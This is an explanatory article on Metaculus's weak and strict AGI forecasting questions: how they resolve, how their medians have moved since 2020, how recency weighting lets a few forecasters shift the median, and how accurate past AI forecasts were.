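- score at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense in reading ambiguous sentences, or a similar test
- match the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, the US college admissions exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
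- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

This wording is from Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), a March 2023 copy of the question. Four separate programs combined would not count. Either a demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from the developers is enough, and in a dispute Anthony and two AI experts would vote. The question resolves to the date when somebody first publicly described the system and its abilities, so it could resolve to a date that has already passed.

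A commenter on Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) thought the four tasks were already almost solved, but the question is still open in late 2026. This may be partly because the resolution rule requires somebody to run these particular tests on one system or a developer to vouch for it. Few developers are likely to publish how many SAT exams they trained on.

Metaculus has edited the question at least once. The text originally defined "an artificial general intelligence". Leong still referred to the "first AGI" on 12 April 2022, but Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) used "weakly general AI" six days later, so the name probably changed around that month. Some copies of the criteria lack the limit on SAT exams, which suggests another edit, though its date is undocumented. Metaculus says its administrators can edit a question at any time but take great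 care over the resolution terms once forecasting has started.

The strict question (number 5121 on the site; the weak one is 3479) also dates from 2020 and has four conditions. One of them is general robotic ability, so a system that only answers exam questions and plays video games can't meet all four. The question is still open, and the latest median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* is 29 April 2030.

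People have recorded both medians for years, so we can compare old readings with recent ones. The Decoder, a news site, reported in 2023 that the weak median had reached January 2026, about 25 years earlier than in early 2020, which puts the early 2020 median at around 2051. The table also draws on Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), Gaensbauer's *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (2022) and Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023). The dates in brackets are the lower and upper quartiles.

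| Date of reading | Weak question | Strict question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | | Comment on Leong |
| February 2021 | 2036 | | Astral Codex Ten |
| October 2021 | 2047 | | Comment on Leong |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | | Leong |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | | Astral Codex Ten |
| 20 April 2022 | 2032 (2026 to 2044) | 2045 (2032 to 2067) | Comment on Gaensbauer |
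| March 2023 | A little over 2 years away | About 10 years away | Leong |
| About late 2024 | May 2027 (Oct 2025 to Jan 2031) | | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | May 2027 (Dec 2025 to May 2030) | | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | Oct 2027 | June 2033 (Oct 2028 to June 2045) | Anthony's question page |
| June 2026 | June 2028 (Nov 2026 to Mar 2032) | Feb 2033 (Mar 2029 to June 2041) | Metaculus |
| About October 2026 | Sept 2027 (Sept 2026 to Nov 2029) | Nov 2030 (Mar 2028 to Oct 2036) | Metaculus |
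| After 10 November 2026 | | Apr 2030 | Metaculus |

The weak median dropped to 2032 within months of the question opening, climbed to 2047 in 2021 and fell again in the spring of 2022. Any claim about how many years the median has moved therefore depends on the starting point. Commenters pointed out at the time that Leong's six-year decrease becomes a four-year increase when measured from August 2020.

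From 2023 to mid-2026, the weak median was usually about two years ahead of the day people read it. Between July 2025 and June 2026 it moved nearly 14 months later, but about 11 of those months reflect the passage of time rather than growing scepticism. The distance to the median grew only from about 22 months to 24. By about October 2026, that distance had shrunk to under a year.

The lower quartile of the October 2026 reading is 23 September 2026. That date had probably already passed, so about a quarter of the probability lay in the past. Some forecasters may believe that an existing system qualifies, and others may not have updated their forecasts. A reader who is sure that no existing system qualifies can discard that quarter and use the original 62.5th percentile as the median, which falls somewhere between September 2027 and November 2029.

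### The move from 2043 to 2039

In early April 2022, after a week of striking AI papers, *[Retracted] It's time for EA leadership to pull the short* called on leaders of the effective altruism movement to sound the alarm about AI timelines. A commenter objected that Metaculus forecasts hadn't meaningfully changed in the past few weeks. Someone replied that the AGI median had moved from 2043 to 2039 over the past week, on a question with 298 forecasters and almost 18 new predictions. The 30th percentile was eight years away.

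The numbers fit the weak question. Its forecaster count rose from 284 to 354 in the month before 12 April, according to a comment on Leong's post, so it passed 298 during that month. The strict question's median was still 2045 on 20 April.

How many people would it take to move the median by four years? Let G be the probability that the old aggregate gave to arrival by 2039, H the average probability that the most recent forecasters gave to it, and w their share of the weight. The new median is 2039 if:

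(1 − w)G + wH = 50%

Nobody recorded G, but the reply contains a clue. A curve with 30% by 2030 and 50% by 2039 rises by about 2.2 percentage points a year. If the old curve had a similar slope near its median of 2043, it gave about 41% by 2039. With the e^√n weights, the recent forecasters would have needed these averages:

| Number of recent forecasts | Share of the weight | Average probability of arrival by 2039 |
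|---|---|---|
| 18 | 43% | 62% |
| 10 | 27% | 75% |
| 6 | 17% | 94% |

So 18 people with fairly moderate views could have moved the published median by four years while the other 280 did nothing.

Those 18 could have been newcomers, existing forecasters who had changed their minds, or existing forecasters who had expected AGI by the 2030s all along and happened to re-enter their forecasts that week. The median can be 2039 in all three cases, because the newest 18 forecasts get the same weight in each, and any old forecasts they replace had very little weight if they were made long before.

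One commenter on Leong's post, basil.halperin, raised the newcomer explanation, which economists call a composition effect. Halperin argued that newcomers and changed minds would be equally informative in a real-money prediction market, but that a shift on a forecasting platform might "just" reflect who had turned up. The number of forecasters had risen by 70 in a month. If all 70 forecast after the 284 people who were there before, they held about 87% of the weight on 12 April. That share is an upper limit, since some of the 284 surely updated as well.

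The published counts do little to separate the explanations. A rise in the number of forecasters shows how many people joined, and a larger rise in the number of predictions shows that some people forecast more than once, but neither shows whether anyone's forecast moved earlier or later. Finding that out would require recalculating the median using only people who had forecast before April, which takes individual forecasts labeled by person. Even Hassoun and colleagues lacked those labels.

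The cause of the rush is just as uncertain. Astral Codex Ten listed three AI milestones from those weeks: the image generator DALL-E 2, the language model PaLM, and Chinchilla, a paper suggesting that developers had been training their models inefficiently. But the blogger had seen four or five comparable advances in the previous decade and found it odd that these had halved the forecast time left until AGI. Another possible explanation was that many of Metaculus's AI forecasters read LessWrong, a forum where Eliezer Yudkowsky had just published a very pessimistic post about AI.

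The shift lasted, whatever its cause. The weak median does not return to the 2040s in any later reading in the table, which would be surprising if the newcomers had only been panicking.

### How much each change to the site matters

Retiring the Metaculus Prediction did not interrupt either series, because both questions have stayed open since 2020 and the medians quoted from them were normally Community Predictions.

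The old limit on narrow curves affects only the first three months of the weak question, up to 22 April 2020. If the question's 180-year scale is evenly spaced, the middle half of a forecaster's curve had to cover at least about eight and a half years, which was a loose limit on a scale that long. Any forecasts it widened lost nearly all their weight once a few hundred other forecasters had joined. The present limit may matter more, because it is about 2.8 years on the same scale, which is wide for someone in 2026 who expects the event within months.

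Automatic withdrawal has had practically no effect on the weak question, whose lifetime is almost 180 years. Under the default setting, a forecast from January 2020 would remain active until 2038.

Manual withdrawals and reaffirmed forecasts are harder to rule out, and their effect on the AGI questions is undocumented. The forecaster count makes the median look more broadly based than it is, because with about 1,900 standing forecasts, the newest 59 or so carry more than half of the weight.

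Recency weighting itself probably didn't change in these years, so it shouldn't create a break.

The main uncertainty about the 2024 rewrite is whether Metaculus recalculated the old parts of its graphs. The API notes by christian don't cover this. Recalculating with the same formula and the same stored forecasts would give the same history, but the result could differ if the new software treated bots, deleted accounts or removed predictions differently.

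The rewritten site lets users zoom in on one period of a forecast graph, as christian announced, so readers can check whether Metaculus recalculated its old medians. The best date to check is 20 April 2022, because the reading from that day includes quartiles for both questions. If today's graph shows a weak median near 2032, with quartiles near 2026 and 2044, Metaculus either kept the old values or reproduced them. A difference of a year or less could come from rounding or the time of day, since the median was falling quickly that month. A larger gap would point to a recalculation, and the 2022 reading would then be the better record of what people saw.

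The biggest recent movement was in the strict median, which fell nearly three years, from February 2033 in June 2026 to April 2030 in November. None of these changes to the site explains the drop, and there was no documented change of method in that period. News about AI is the most likely cause, but newcomers could also have played a large part. Metaculus showed a rounded count of 1.9k forecasters in both June and November, which could hide up to about 100 arrivals, more than enough to hold most of the weight in the median.

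### Checking a quoted median

To check a quoted median, a reader first needs to know which question it came from. A link identifies the question, and Leong's 2023 post links to both. Without a link, the description usually helps. In February 2021, Astral Codex Ten reported that Metaculus predicted the "first AGI" in 2036. The post lists the weak question's four tests, so the figure came from that question, under its old name. The question was still open, so the figure was almost certainly the Community Prediction. A reader can find the quartiles and the number of forecasters in the question's history for 8 February 2021.

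The April 2022 figures under Gaensbauer's post are a good example of how to quote these medians. The commenter named each question and listed its quartiles, and the comment is dated. It omits only the number of forecasters, and the comments on Leong's post give a rough figure of at least 354 for the weak question. The commenter also warned that new forecasters had been joining and that meeting the criteria wouldn't mean replacing all human tasks.

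The 2025 forum post *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* is more typical. It complained that Metaculus had been "at 2030 on AGI" early in the year and had since moved to 2033. The post doesn't specify the question in that sentence, but only the strict one fits. In late October 2025 the strict median was June 2033, with quartiles of October 2028 and June 2045 and about 1,800 forecasters, while the weak median was October 2027. The post presented the move as people kicking the can down the road. Part of the three-year shift only reflected the months that had passed, and a year later the strict median was back at 2030.

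Confusing the two questions can produce large errors. Someone who compared the 2021 figure of 2036 with the 2025 figure of 2033, both labelled "AGI", would conclude that forecasts had moved three years earlier, when the weak median had moved about nine years earlier, from 2036 to 2027. Comparing Leong's 2036 from 12 April 2022 with the strict median of 2045 from 20 April gives an even worse result, a nine-year rise during a week when the weak median fell by four years.

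### How accurate the AI forecasts have been

Metaculus analysed its own record on AI after Grilo's figures led to a claim that the Community Prediction was "near chance" on AI questions. It used a larger sample than Grilo's, with 64 resolved binary questions and 88 resolved continuous ones. It scored the continuous questions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For a date question, the CRPS is the Brier score of the forecast's implied probability that the event will happen by date x, averaged over every x on the scale. Lower is better for both scores.

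| | Brier score, binary questions | CRPS, continuous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed forecast (50% or a flat curve) | 0.250 | 0.172 |

On continuous questions, the Community Prediction clearly beat the flat curve, and Metaculus estimated a less than 0.1% chance of doing so by luck. On binary questions, it was closer to the baseline, though Metaculus noted that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time on questions this uncertain.

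On continuous AI questions, the Community Prediction also did slightly better than the Metaculus Prediction, the opposite of the result across all topics. The staff who ran the analysis explained that the Community Prediction had been overconfident on the worst of these questions and that extremising made this worse. Readers interested in AI dates therefore may not have lost much when Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction.

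The sample provides little evidence about AGI itself. It includes questions on company funding, legislation and the popularity of research fields, and Metaculus acknowledged that doing well on these doesn't guarantee a good forecast on any particular AI question. Like Grilo's sample, it also can't be used to test forecasts made decades ahead.

*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, an independent study of 259 AI questions, found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected more AI progress than occurred. The weak question has since added a little evidence in the same direction. Its median was about mid-2025 in March 2023 and January 2026 later that year, and both dates have passed with the question still open. But a well-calibrated median should be too early about half the time, and the question may still be open partly because nobody has put one system through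 all four tests.
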